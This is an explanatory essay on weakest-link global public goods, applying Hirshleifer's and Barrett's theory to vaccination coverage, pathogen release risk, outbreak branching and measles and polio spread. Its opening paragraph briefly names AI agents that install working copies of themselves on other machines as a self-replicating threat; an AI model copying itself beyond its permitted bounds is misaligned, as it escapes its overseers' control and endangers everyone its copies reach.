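# Defence Against Self-Replicating Threats as a Weakest-Link Global Public Good

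## What is a weakest-link public good?

A weakest-link public good is a shared benefit whose amount depends on the party that contributes least. Disease eradication is the standard example, because every country must keep guarding against a disease while it still circulates in one of them. Economists worked out the theory in the 1980s, and writers on global health later took it up. The theory also seems to apply to other things that spread by copying themselves, such as computer worms (programs that pass from one machine to the next without human help) and AI agents that can install working copies of themselves on other machines. If it does, a country that has spent heavily on its own defences is still only about as safe as the least careful country allows.

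### Public goods and free riding

A public good has two properties: one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can exclude others from using it. National defence has both properties, and bread has neither. Some goods have only one. Satellite television leaves no less for the next viewer, but the broadcaster can lock out people who have not paid, so economists call it a club good. Anyone may fish in open water, but every catch leaves fewer fish. *Global Public Goods* (Biscaye, Clarke and colleagues, 2016) quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 definition, that each person's consumption "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good". This covers only the first property, and later definitions add the second. A global public good is one whose benefits reach people in most or all countries.

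*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate, the eradication of disease and a low risk of world war as examples of global public goods, and asks whether the safety of advanced AI is one too. It argues that it might be, because a company that makes its AI system safer pays the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to other people, so companies left to themselves will probably do too little.

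The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), illustrates the free-rider problem with star-gazing. If a town cuts its light pollution, everybody gets a better view of a meteor shower, including the people who did nothing to help. Each resident therefore has a reason to leave the effort to the neighbours, and if they all do, the sky stays bright.

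Within a country, the government can break this deadlock because it can tax people and punish those who do not pay. Countries have no such authority above them. The United Nations cannot levy taxes, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Barrett concludes that any arrangement for supplying a public good across borders must be self-enforcing, meaning each country must find it worthwhile to keep its commitments. How hard that is depends a good deal on how the countries' contributions combine.

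### Contributions need not add up

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to many public goods do not simply add up, contrary to what economists had usually assumed. Cuts in carbon emissions do add up, so if one country cuts nine units and another cuts eight, the total falls by seventeen, whoever makes the cuts. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells Hirshleifer's main example of a good that works differently, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each islander builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so the height of that one dyke determines everyone's protection. Other writers have added the examples of a convoy, which sails at the speed of its slowest ship, and a pretty village, which one eyesore spoils.

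Hirshleifer called the rule that turns separate contributions into a total the "social composition function". Most economists now call it the aggregation technology. Write q for what each country contributes and Q for the total that all of them enjoy. Under the weakest-link rule Q is the smallest q. Under the best-shot rule Q is the largest q, and under the summation rule Q is the sum of them all. Suppose that three countries contribute 9, 8 and 2:

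| Contributions | Weakest-link: Q = min(q) | Best-shot: Q = max(q) | Summation: Q = sum(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 2 | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| 12, 8, 2 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 9, 8, 3 | 3 | 9 | 20 |

In the second row, the most generous country raises its contribution from 9 to 12. The best-shot and summation totals rise by three, but the weakest-link total doesn't change. In the third row, the least generous country raises its contribution from 2 to 3, which increases the weakest-link total by 50%.

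Barrett's chapter gives a disease example for two of the rules. Knowing how to make a polio vaccine is a best-shot good, because a private American foundation paid for the research behind both of the main vaccines and the whole world uses them. Barrett applies the weakest-link rule to antibiotic resistance, because resistant bacteria that arise in one careless country can spread to all the others.

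### Why the minimum rule should weaken free riding

Hirshleifer predicted that countries acting separately would fall least short of the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule, further short under summation, and furthest short under best-shot. This may be surprising, since under the weakest-link rule a single laggard can limit what every country gets.

The reason is that anyone who tries to free ride on the good prevents it from being provided. Brooks reproduces an example from a 1998 textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer, in which two players can each contribute 1 towards a good that is worth 2 to each of them. The good is provided only if both contribute. If both do, each gains 1. If only one does, that player loses 1 and the other gains nothing. If neither does, neither gains or loses. A player who expects the other to contribute therefore gains 1 by contributing too, and nothing by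 holding back.

Under a summation rule, the temptation to free-ride returns. If each payment of 1 gives both players 0.75 and both pay, each receives 1.5, a net gain of 0.5. But a player's own payment brings that player back only 0.75, so each does better by keeping the money, whatever the other does. As a result, neither pays and the good is not provided. The temptation is stronger still under a best-shot rule, because every contribution except the largest is wasted. (A best-shot good may still be provided if one country's own benefit exceeds the full cost, since that country then has reason to pay for all of it.) Harrison and Hirshleifer report laboratory results consistent with this ranking of the three rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

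The good outcome is still not certain. In the textbook game, it is also stable for nobody to contribute, because a player who expects the other to hold back does best by holding back too. The players in the game are also identical, whereas countries differ from one another.

Hirshleifer took up the case of unequal players in a short correction to the original paper. The 1983 article had contained a faulty diagram. It drew one party's preferences as though that party still gained something when the other party's contribution rose above its own, and under a strict minimum rule it gains nothing. With the diagram repaired, Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, shows that each party has a highest level that it would ever be willing to contribute, however much the other does. The outcome settles at the lower of the two levels. The efficient amount, which is best for the two parties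 taken together, lies somewhere between the lower level and the higher one. So some under-provision remains, and it comes from the party that wants less protection or finds it harder to afford. (The faulty diagram would have been nearer the truth for what economists now call weaker-link goods, where the smallest contributions count most but larger ones still help.)

Suppose two countries each pay q²/2 to build their defences to level q, so each further unit costs more than the last. If both value a unit of protection at 4, then under the weakest-link rule each will build to 4 provided the other does, and 4 is also the best level for the pair. Under summation each country also builds 4, for a total of 8, but the best total for the pair is 16. If one country instead values a unit at 1 and the other at 7, the total under summation is still 8 and the ideal is still 16. Under the weakest-link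 rule, protection falls to 1, while the ideal is still 4.

With these numbers, Hirshleifer's ranking holds for similar countries and reverses for very dissimilar ones. Adding countries makes the ranking more likely to hold, because under summation each country takes account of a smaller share of the common benefit. With ten countries and the same cost formula, summation yields a tenth of the ideal, and the weakest-link rule does worse than that only if the least interested country values protection at under a tenth of the average. Gaps that large could exist between a rich state and one in a civil war.

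Similarity between players does not guarantee efficiency either. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study players who look the same from outside but who each know only their own cost of contributing. Several outcomes are possible, and even the best is inefficient.

Brooks makes the more basic complaint that Anarchia does not fit the theory it is supposed to illustrate. A nervous islander can build a dyke around their whole plot, including the inland side. Suppose two people divide a square island down the middle. Each has a coastline as long as two sides of the square, and an inland wall adds a third. The nervous owner can build all three sides and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. This is wasteful, because if the neighbour then builds along the other coast, the two will have built five sides of dyke where four would have protected the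 island. But the nervous owner's safety no longer depends on the lowest dyke, and the two owners can have quite different levels of protection.

The same objection applies to real threats. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett classes defence against a bioterrorist attack as a weakest-link good because a pathogen released anywhere endangers everyone. He then predicts that countries, unable to count on one another to prevent an attack, will spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccine. Like an inland dyke, a stockpile protects a country when defences elsewhere fail. The cheaper and more reliable such protection is, the less accurately the minimum rule describes that country's position.

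### Barrett's five classes

Hirshleifer's three rules concern how much each party gives, but countries also face problems that are not about amounts. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts global public goods into five classes. Single best effort goods, such as deflecting an asteroid, need only one country or a few acting together. Weakest link goods, such as disease eradication and securing nuclear materials, depend on the states that contribute the least. Aggregate effort goods, such as slowing climate change, depend on the combined effort of all states. Mutual restraint covers things that states should not do, such as using nuclear weapons. Coordination requires everyone to do the same thing, such as adopting one standard for measuring time.

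Barrett's single best effort, weakest link and aggregate effort correspond to Hirshleifer's best-shot, weakest-link and summation rules. Barrett also judges how hard each class is to supply, in a table that AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces. In Barrett's judgement, agreements on aggregate effort and mutual restraint are hard to enforce. Enforcement is not a problem for common standards, and normally not for single best efforts. For weakest links, enforcement is hard "except when provision requires only coordination". That exception covers cases in which each country wants to do its part once it is sure that the others will, as in the textbook game. In other cases, some country would rather not do its part even if all the others had, so assurance alone is not enough to change its choice.

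The classes apply to particular tasks, not to whole subjects. Infectious disease appears twice in Barrett's table because eradication is a weakest-link task and suppressing an outbreak at its source is a single-best-effort task. AI Impacts similarly treats the technical work of making a superintelligent system safe as a single best effort. It treats the need for governments not to seize the system's benefits for themselves as mutual restraint. Its post classes no task as weakest-link, though it does not discuss AI systems that copy themselves.

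### Threats that copy themselves

A self-replicating threat is anything harmful that makes copies of itself, which can then make further copies. Viruses and bacteria do this in living bodies, and worms do it in computers. Carbon dioxide does not copy itself, so the harm it does grows in step with the amount a country emits. With a self-replicating threat, the amount released at the start can matter very little. A single infected traveller may start a pandemic, or the infection may spread no further.

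Which of the two is more likely depends on the reproduction number. R0 is the average number of new infections, or new copies, that each existing one causes when no defences are in place. R is the same average with defences working. The threat grows only while R exceeds one. At an R of 2, one case leads to two new cases, then four, and 1,024 in the tenth round. At an R of 0.8, a thousand cases lead to 800, then 640, and the outbreak dies out after about 4,000 further infections. Defences can slow a threat without stopping it. For example, if R0 is 3 and defences block half of all transmission, R is 1.5 and the threat still grows.

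R is an average for a particular place, so the same virus can be dying out in one country and growing next door. This is one reason to expect the minimum rule to apply, because a country where R stays above one can keep sending new cases to all the others. But it is also a reason for doubt, because a country's own defences can stop those cases from causing an epidemic. If they hold R at 0.8, each imported case leads on average to only four more before the chain ends, which is a nuisance and an expense. When does defence against self-replicating threats follow the minimum rule, and where it does, what raises the minimum?

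## Why can one gap undo the defence against something that copies itself?

Vaccination lowers R by leaving each infected person with fewer people to infect. If p is the immune share of the population, then R = (1 − p)R0, where R0 is the value of R when nobody is immune.

The disease dies out if R is below one, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/R0, the critical coverage. For polio, *Global Disease Eradication* (Barrett, 2003) takes R0 to be about 6, which gives a critical coverage of 1 − 1/6, or 83%. Measles spreads more easily, and *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination* (Truelove, Graham and colleagues, 2019) gives its usual R0 as 12 to 18 and its critical coverage as 92–94%.

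These percentages refer to people who are immune. Barrett assumes for convenience that the vaccine always works, but if a polio vaccine worked in only 90% of recipients, a country would have to vaccinate about 93% of its population to make 83% immune.

### The minimum condition

Barrett gives each country its own coverage, from p1 for the first country to pN for the last. A country eliminates the disease if its coverage reaches the critical level, 1 − 1/R0. The world eradicates it only if every country does so, which means that the lowest coverage, min(p1, ..., pN), must reach that level. This is Hirshleifer's minimum rule with coverage in place of dyke height and a threshold added. The island always benefits somewhat when its lowest dyke is raised by a metre. Increasing the lowest coverage from 40% to 60% would prevent many polio cases, but it would bring eradication no nearer unless the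 country then reached the critical level of 83%.

Suppose that ten countries of equal size face polio. Nine have made 95% of their people immune, and the tenth has reached 60%. The average is 91.5%, well above the critical level. But R in the tenth country is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so the virus spreads there. The spread slows as people recover and become immune, until new infections roughly keep pace with births of people who aren't immune. The disease persists, and none of the nine can end it by raising its own coverage from 95% to 100%.

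The average does not decide the outcome, because people mostly meet others who live near them. An infected person in the tenth country mostly meets people from that country, 40% of whom are susceptible, and the high immunity of the other nine countries does little to slow the virus there. If the world mixed evenly, only 8.5% of the people an infected person met would be susceptible. R would then be 0.085 × 6, or about 0.5, and polio would die out everywhere.

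Suppose everyone makes the same share of their contacts abroad, spread evenly over the other nine countries. With the numbers above, the other countries' immunity makes up for the gap, and polio dies out, only if that share is more than 60%. At 10%, each round of infection across the ten countries still ends up about 2.2 times as large as the last, until immunity from infection slows it. Few real countries can come close to 60%, so for most purposes the minimum is a much better guide than the average.

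Barrett's condition applies only to countries large enough to sustain the disease. He cites research from 1966 finding that measles stays endemic only in countries with at least half a million people, because smaller ones have too few births to sustain the virus. An island state with poor vaccination coverage may have a terrible epidemic and then be free of measles until a traveller brings it back.

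### What the other nine countries keep, and what they lose

The nine careful countries still benefit a good deal from their spending. R is 0.3 in each of them, so an imported case starts a cluster that averages 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 cases, including the imported one. A hundred imported cases in a year would cause about 43 further infections. In a country with no immunity, a single imported case could start an epidemic that infected almost everybody.

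The nine must keep vaccinating. If births replace 2% of the population each year, a country that is 95% immune and stops vaccinating newborns will fall below 83% immunity in six or seven years. The next imported case could then start an epidemic. *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) describes a "honeymoon period" of this kind, in which cases are rare but the number of susceptible people is growing. It cites measles in Mongolia in 2001 and in Burkina Faso in 2009 as examples of the massive outbreaks that can follow.

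Klepac and colleagues' definitions reflect this difference. After elimination, a country may have to keep up its defences to prevent the disease from returning, while after eradication there is no more risk of reintroduction. Barrett mentions that Botswana eliminated smallpox and then got it back from South Africa. Barrett also quotes the public health researcher Alan Hinman, who warned that elimination may be a poor investment even where eradication is a good one, because keeping cases at zero while still vaccinating is so expensive. So the gap in the tenth country costs the other nine the end of the threat, and the savings that would come with it, but it leaves most of their protection in place. (Whether the tenth country would gain by closing the gap is another matter, and in Barrett's model it sometimes would not.)

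In *Can game theory help to vaccinate the world?*, Freiberger (2022) puts the loss more strongly, writing that a country which tolerates a disease makes it impossible for its neighbours to eliminate it. The article describes a model by Klepac and colleagues in which two countries each choose how many people to vaccinate. Freiberger's claim is right if elimination means having no cases at all. If it means that no chain of infection keeps itself going, the nine countries in the example have already eliminated polio.

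Health agencies use something like the second meaning. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) treats measles as endemic again in a country once the same lineage of the virus has circulated there for at least 12 months. It applies a minimum rule to the region as a whole. The Americas lost their measles-free status in November 2025 because transmission had become established again in Canada (PAHO, 2025). All the other countries kept their own status, according to a PAHO news update from that month relayed by Searchlight (2025).

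A year later the United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their measles elimination status too, as Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports. By then Canada had stopped the outbreak that led to the loss of its own status, PAHO's director said in remarks carried by 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026). The episode shows that the weakest link need not be a poor country and can change from one year to the next. The certification rule can't show how measles moves between countries, since PAHO could have chosen a different rule.

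### Gaps inside a country

The argument against using the world average also applies to national averages. The formula 1 − 1/R0 assumes that people mix evenly within each country, and they don't. Parents who refuse vaccines often live near one another, and so do families far from a clinic.

Truelove and colleagues worked out a single factor by which to multiply R to correct for clustering of unvaccinated people. They measured how much more likely than average an unvaccinated person's neighbours are to be unvaccinated, at each distance from home, and combined this with data on how far from home people meet one another. If the factor is 1.5, for example, an apparent R of 0.8 is really 1.2. In their most clustered scenarios, the critical coverage rises from 83% to 91% for polio and from 93% to 96% for measles.

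Another simulation introduced one infected person into a population of 100,000, using a virus with an R0 of 15, similar to measles. With 95% of people immune, this almost never led to an outbreak if the people without immunity were scattered at random, but it did so 23% of the time if they were strongly clustered. Clustering made much less difference at 85% immunity, where outbreaks were likely anyway. Correcting for clustering in survey data from Tanzania in 2010, where coverage was 92%, raised the estimate of R from 1.17 to 1.83. This may help explain why measles kept circulating there despite coverage close to the target.

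Local vaccination coverage can fall far below the average. Truelove and colleagues mention an Amish community in Ohio where coverage may have been as low as 8%, in a state where more than 92% of kindergarten children were vaccinated. The community had 380 confirmed measles cases in 2014. In the German county of Reutlingen, average coverage was 95.1%, but *Local measles vaccination gaps in Germany and the role of vaccination providers* found kindergartens with anything from 14% to 100%. PAHO's director, in remarks published by PAHO (2025), asked for 95% coverage with two doses "across all communities, without exception". The weakest link may therefore be a single district or religious community, and a country can meet the target on average while still having local gaps that allow outbreaks.

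### The first release

So far we have considered disease that is already in circulation. For a new pathogen, or one that could escape from a laboratory, the first line of defence is to prevent its release. Suppose there are 100 jurisdictions (territories that each set their own level of defence, usually countries). In 99 of them the chance of a release in any year is 0.1%, and in the last it is 20%. If the releases are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.999⁹⁹ × 0.8, or about 27.5%.

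| Change in yearly release risk | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| No change | 27.5% |
| The 99 careful jurisdictions halve their risk | 23.9% |
| The 99 careful jurisdictions cut their risk to zero | 20.0% |
| The careless jurisdiction halves its risk | 18.5% |
| The careless jurisdiction cuts its risk to 0.1% | 9.5% |

Halving the risk in the one careless jurisdiction does more good than removing it from the 99 others. The 99 still matter a little, so this isn't quite the minimum rule. The result also depends on how bad the worst jurisdiction is. If its risk were 1% instead of 20%, it would still be ten times as careless as any other, but the total risk would be about 10.3% and most of it would come from the 99. Halving the risk in each of the 99 would then bring the total down to 5.8%, while halving it in the careless one would only bring it down to 9.9%.

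The damage from a bomb or a chemical leak stays near the place where the defence failed, so a careful jurisdiction that faces a 0.1% risk of a chemical leak can make its own people twice as safe by halving that risk. If the threat is a pathogen that will spread to everyone once it is out, the same jurisdiction faces the full 27.5% risk. Even if it cuts its own share to zero, the risk is still 27.5% to one decimal place.

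### Does an introduction take hold?

The release example assumes that every release spreads, but an infected traveller may recover before infecting anyone, even where R is well above one. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* describes the usual way to estimate the chance of this, which is to model the outbreak as a branching process. The model assumes a large population in which each case starts its own line of infections, independent of the others.

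In the simplest version, the next thing to happen to an infected person is either a recovery or a new infection, and a new infection is R times as likely. The chance that recovery comes first is therefore 1/(1 + R). Let q be the chance that everything descending from one case eventually dies out. Either the person recovers first, and the line ends there, or the person infects somebody, and there are now two lines that must both die out. So

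q = 1/(1 + R) + [R/(1 + R)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = 1/R. If R is one or less, the outbreak is certain to die out. If R is above one, it dies out with probability 1/R, so the chance that a single introduction takes hold is 1 − 1/R.

In the tenth country of the polio example, where R is 2.4, a single introduction would take hold 58% of the time. Each introduction succeeds or fails independently, so the chance that at least one of n takes hold is 1 − (1/R)ⁿ, which reaches 99% with five introductions. In a country with 80% coverage, just short of the critical level, R is 1.2 and a single introduction takes hold only 17% of the time. Such a country could easily avoid an epidemic for years and conclude that its defences were good enough. But the chance of an epidemic is 84% after ten introductions and 97% after twenty. In the nine countries where R is 0.3, the chance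 of an epidemic remains zero however many infected travellers arrive.

This is how a persistent gap in one country exposes the smaller gaps in others. A country slightly below the critical level will probably avoid an epidemic if the disease arrives once, but if cases keep coming from a neighbour, one will eventually start an epidemic. Each case has the same chance of doing so whenever it arrives, so the country can't tell from a quiet year how close it is to an epidemic. According to *Insights into the Evolution and Emergence of a Novel Infectious Disease*, when each introduction has only a small chance of taking hold, the number before one does is inherently unpredictable, because its standard deviation is about as large as its average.

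The simple model doesn't account for some people infecting many others while most infect few or none. This variation makes any one introduction more likely to fail. *Risk Assessment of Novel Coronavirus COVID-19 Outbreaks Outside China* includes it by using a more uneven distribution of new infections. With that distribution and an R of 2.4, the chance that a single introduction takes hold drops from 58% to 48%, but the chance that at least one of five takes hold drops only from 99% to 96%.

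Measles arrived in Israel repeatedly in 2025. *Genomic and Epidemiologic Insights into Ongoing Measles Outbreak, Israel, 2025–2026* lists travellers who returned infected from Serbia, Vietnam, Russia and Thailand. Their chains of infection ended after one or two cases. Israel still had 3,203 cases between April 2025 and the end of February 2026, 82.7% of them in unvaccinated people.

### Evidence that gaps reseed other places

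If this is right, infections should be traceable from poorly protected places to other places. Genetic sequencing helps trace them because viruses pick up small mutations as they spread, so closely related samples probably belong to the same chain of transmission.

De Arcos-Jiménez, Martínez-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Social Determinants and Outbreak Dynamics of the 2025 Measles Epidemic in Mexico*, analysed 6,892 confirmed cases. About 65% of them were in the northern state of Chihuahua, where only 65.6% of children had received the vaccine in 2023. Of 207 sequenced virus samples, 203 belonged to a single lineage, which was found in 24 states. A state's distance from Chihuahua accounted for about 75% of the variation in when it had its first case, and each further 100 kilometres added five or six days. The other four samples, all from Oaxaca in the south, belonged to a different lineage.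 Measles reached Oaxaca about five weeks later than its distance from Chihuahua would predict, which suggests a separate importation.

This looks very much like an outbreak spreading from one badly protected state to the rest of the country. But the sequences cover only about 3% of cases, too few to reconstruct who infected whom. Average vaccination coverage also had no clear relationship with cases per head across the states, perhaps because the important gaps were in particular municipalities. And laboratories had first identified the lineage in Ontario, Canada, so Chihuahua was not the original source.

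The Texas measles outbreak of 2025 is harder to interpret. Juntawong, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Genome Sequencing of Measles Virus from 2025 Outbreak, Texas, USA*, found that the earliest samples came mostly from Gaines County, the centre of an outbreak in undervaccinated communities, and that closely related viruses appeared later in other counties. They think the virus multiplied locally and then spread, but they can't rule out several introductions of similar viruses. They also couldn't tell in which direction measles had moved between Texas and other states.

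The evidence for polio covers more countries and a longer period. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Etsano, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014) describes northern Nigeria, which had never interrupted transmission, as a reservoir from which polio returned to 26 previously polio-free countries after 2003. An outbreak confirmed in May 2013 caused 198 cases in Somalia and others in Kenya and Ethiopia. *Assessing and Mitigating the Risks for Polio Outbreaks in Polio-Free Countries* reports that sequencing traced this outbreak to Nigeria and linked cases in Cameroon and Equatorial Guinea to a Nigerian virus that had probably circulated undetected in the region for some time. Both outbreaks appeared to be under control by 2015, according to *Progress Toward Polio Eradication*, so these countries were able to stop the virus again while it was still circulating elsewhere.

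da Silva Candido, Dellicour and colleagues (2025), in *Historical and current spatiotemporal patterns of wild and vaccine-derived poliovirus spread*, reconstructed older routes from 1,572 sequences of wild poliovirus. In the branch of the family tree that covers mainly West and Central Africa, they estimate that Nigeria exported the virus 21 times, compared with six or seven times for Chad, the next largest source. Most exports went to immediate neighbours, and they found no pair of countries in which each had infected the other. One-way traffic is what one would expect if a few places keep the virus going and the rest receive it. But the sequences represent only about 0.2% of the wild polio cases of this type reported between 1980 and 2015, so some routes may be missing and others may have run through a third country.

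The same researchers also compared two more recent outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio, which occurs when the weakened live virus in the oral vaccine spreads among under-immunised people and regains its ability to paralyse. Both began in northern Nigeria and reached many of the same countries. In the first, which peaked in 2020, an estimated 72.6% of young children in a typical affected Nigerian district were immune to this type of polio, compared with 0.3% in the other affected countries. Countries had dropped this type from the routine oral vaccine in 2016. The virus spread quickly, and borders did not slow it. By the time of the second outbreak, vaccination in response to the first had raised immunity in the other countries to about 65%, and the virus slowed at the borders.

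The researchers think immunity explains the difference, though their software could not test this directly. If they are right, the first outbreak spread so far mainly because the countries that received the virus had much larger gaps in immunity than the country it came from.

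## Which parts of the defence do not depend on the weakest country?

Besides eradication, defence against disease requires inventing vaccines and detecting the first cases of new outbreaks. Both tasks can go well even if some countries do nothing. *A conceptual framework for understanding global and transnational public goods for health* (Sandler and Arce, 2002) classifies health activities by the two properties that define a public good and by how separate contributions combine. It finds that some of these activities need international cooperation, "but certainly not all".

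### A test for each task

Considering what would happen if a weak contributor stopped contributing, or if a strong one doubled its contribution, can help to show whether a task depends on the minimum, the sum or the maximum of the contributions. If the contributions are 9, 8 and 2, losing the 2 reduces the minimum to zero and the sum from 19 to 17, but the maximum is still 9. Doubling the 9 instead raises the sum to 28 and the maximum to 18, but the minimum is still 2.

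| Task | A weak contributor drops to zero | A strong contributor doubles its effort | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a vaccine | Nothing changes | Success is likelier or comes sooner | Best-shot |
| Building a world stock of doses | The stock shrinks by that country's share | The stock grows by that country's share | Summation |
| Detecting outbreaks early | Outbreaks that start there come to light late | Outbreaks that start elsewhere come to light sooner | Mixed |
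| Stopping an outbreak at its source | Nothing changes, unless the outbreak is there | The response is faster or larger | Best-shot |
| Slowing drug resistance | Resistant strains arise more often | They arise a little less often | Between summation and minimum |
| Eradicating a disease | The campaign fails | Nothing changes | Minimum |

For vaccines, the best-shot rule is most accurate in hindsight, because nobody knows beforehand which team will succeed. If ten independent teams each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, so the money spent on the other nine is not wasted. A second success can also be useful. Arce and Sandler (2001) point out in *Transnational public goods* that the world benefited from both Jonas Salk's injected polio vaccine and Albert Sabin's oral one. They call this a better-shot good, meaning that the largest contribution counts most but smaller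 ones still help.

A task that depends on the strongest countries may be neglected if those countries don't care about it. In a monograph on regional public goods, Arce and Sandler (2002) cite an estimate that less than 10% of the world's research spending goes to 90% of its diseases. Drug companies had little interest in a malaria cure, for example, because the people who needed it could pay very little.

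A stock of vaccine doses follows the summation rule only if countries share it. *COVID-19 Activities* (2023), which analyses the pandemic response as a set of public goods, applies this rule to protective equipment. A central store could send masks and gowns wherever cases were surging, as an insurance pool pays whichever member has a loss, but countries mostly kept their own stocks. The same reasoning applies to vaccines. A dose given to one person cannot go to another, so the public good is the insurance that sharing provides, not the doses.

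### Detection and containment

Early detection is harder to classify. The Arce and Sandler monograph argues that disease surveillance is a weakest-link good because the least reliable information determines how well prepared a region is. Its example is the 1994 plague in India, when a lack of regional monitoring stations delayed reports and the information that arrived was poor. *COVID-19 Activities* also lists outbreak tracking under the weakest-link rule, but elsewhere it describes tracking and tracing as a threshold task, which achieves little until it covers most infections and contacts.

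Suppose that outbreaks are equally likely to start in any of ten countries. Nine countries catch 95% of their outbreaks early, and the tenth catches 60%. The world then catches 91.5% early, which is the average of the ten rates. If outbreaks were more likely to start in some countries, those countries would count for more. Economists call this a weighted sum. The minimum, 60%, is the chance of catching an outbreak early if it starts in the weakest country. That matters a great deal if a single missed outbreak could be catastrophic. It also matters in an eradication campaign, because the last reservoir of the virus can go undetected in one country with poor surveillance.

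Barrett classes stopping an outbreak at its source as a single-best-effort good, because one well-equipped team can do it for everyone. But the country where the outbreak starts has to report it and let the team in. That country may not be the one with the weakest defences, though poor surveillance makes a late report more likely. One team is no longer enough if the infection has already reached twenty countries.

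*COVID-19 Activities* treats quarantine as weakest-link, because infected people who slip through the laxest quarantine can carry the virus everywhere. Under the test, however, quarantine seems to depend less on the weakest country. If one country stops quarantining arrivals, the others can still quarantine travellers from that country, and a stricter quarantine will catch more of them.

### Drug resistance

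Barrett also applies the minimum rule to antibiotic resistance, but resistance may be more like the accidental release of a pathogen. A resistant strain can arise in any country that misuses antibiotics, so the world avoids one only if every country avoids one. If the countries' risks are independent, the world's chance of avoiding a resistant strain is the product of each country's chance.

In the earlier example of 99 careful jurisdictions and a careless one, cutting the careless jurisdiction's risk by one percentage point lowers the total risk by about 0.9 points, compared with about 0.7 for cutting a combined one point from the careful ones. The careless jurisdiction matters so much mainly because it has 20 points of risk to remove, while the other 99 have fewer than 10 in total.

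Of the six tasks, only eradication clearly follows the minimum rule. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Infectious Disease* (2006), Barrett argues that smallpox eradication may have brought a higher return than any other public investment, but that similar opportunities are unlikely to come again. Barrett expects surveillance and knowledge, particularly of new vaccines, to bring the highest returns among international health goods. If that is right, the best investments still available are mostly in tasks that one badly defended country can't undo.

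### Weaker links

Arce and Sandler (2001) argue that pure weakest-link and best-shot goods are uncommon in international affairs, and that milder versions may be more relevant. In one of these, the weaker-link good, effort above the smallest contribution can still do some good. Their examples include pest control and even Hirshleifer's dyke, since a higher wall along one stretch of a hilly island may protect some of the land behind it.

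The economist Richard Cornes suggested a formula in 1993 that covers the whole range of cases, and Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, worked out many of its consequences. If all N countries have equal weight, the formula is the generalised mean:

Q = [(q₁^ρ + q₂^ρ + ... + q_N^ρ)/N]^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ determines how much the small contributions count. At ρ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As ρ falls, the result moves towards the smallest contribution, and as ρ rises, it moves towards the largest. The following table applies it to nine contributions of 95 and one of 60:

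| ρ | Name | Total | Value of one more point from the weakest country, relative to one from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 91.5 | 1 |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric mean | 90.7 | 1.6 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 89.8 | 2.5 |
| −10 | | 74.9 | 157 |
| −∞ (as a limit) | Minimum | 60 | Points from the others are worth nothing |

The harmonic mean is much closer to the average than to the minimum, but an extra point from the weakest country still raises it two and a half times as much as an extra point from any other. The product rule for accidental releases also belongs in this table, since ranking outcomes by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the geometric mean.

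None of the milder versions describes eradication. If these numbers are percentages of people immune to polio, the harmonic mean of 89.8 is well above the critical coverage of 83%, yet the virus keeps circulating in the tenth country. The milder versions better suit tasks where partial success is useful. Cornes and Hartley's work is purely theoretical, so it does not show which value of ρ fits any actual disease.

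The formula also shows why the test needs both thought experiments. When ρ is zero or negative, a single contribution of zero reduces the total to zero, as it does under the minimum rule, so only the doubling experiment can distinguish the two. For contributions of 9, 8 and 2, the harmonic mean is 4.1. Doubling the 9 raises it to 4.4 and doubling the 2 raises it to 6.2, whereas under the minimum rule doubling the 9 would have no effect. When ρ is between zero and one, one country's failure is less serious. If nine countries contribute 95 and the tenth contributes nothing, the total at ρ = 0.5 is still 77.

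### One stable outcome instead of many

Suppose again that two countries each value a unit of protection at 4 and pay q²/2 to build their defences to level q. Under the strict minimum rule, if both have built to 3, neither wants to change. Building higher alone would add no protection, and cutting back would lose protection worth more than the money saved. The same is true at 1, or at any other common level up to 4. Cornes and Hartley prove more generally that any common level is stable if it doesn't exceed what the least interested country would choose for itself.

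The minimum rule has this effect because it has a sharp corner wherever contributions are equal. If one country cuts back a little, the total falls by the full amount, but if it adds a little, the total doesn't rise. The generalised mean is smooth, so from any common level, a small addition by one of the two countries raises the total by half as much. An extra unit of effort is therefore worth about 2 to the country that makes it. A country will build more as long as the next unit costs less than 2, and cut back if its last unit cost more. With these costs, both countries settle at a level of 2.

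This is the intuition behind Cornes and Hartley's result that a weaker-link good has a single equilibrium, an outcome in which no country would gain by changing only its own contribution. The result is best read as applying to outcomes in which countries provide some of the good. When ρ is negative, there is also an equilibrium in which no country contributes, because one country's effort achieves nothing unless the others contribute too.

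In the single outcome, both countries build to a level of 2 and each gains 6 after costs, but each would gain 8 if both built to 4. With ten countries, an extra unit of effort by one raises the total by only a tenth of a unit, so each stops at 0.4 and gains about 1.5. Cornes and Hartley find the same pattern even when ρ is so low that the rule is almost the strict minimum. In one version of their ten-player example, each player contributes one eleventh of their income, whereas in the best outcome under the strict minimum each contributes half.

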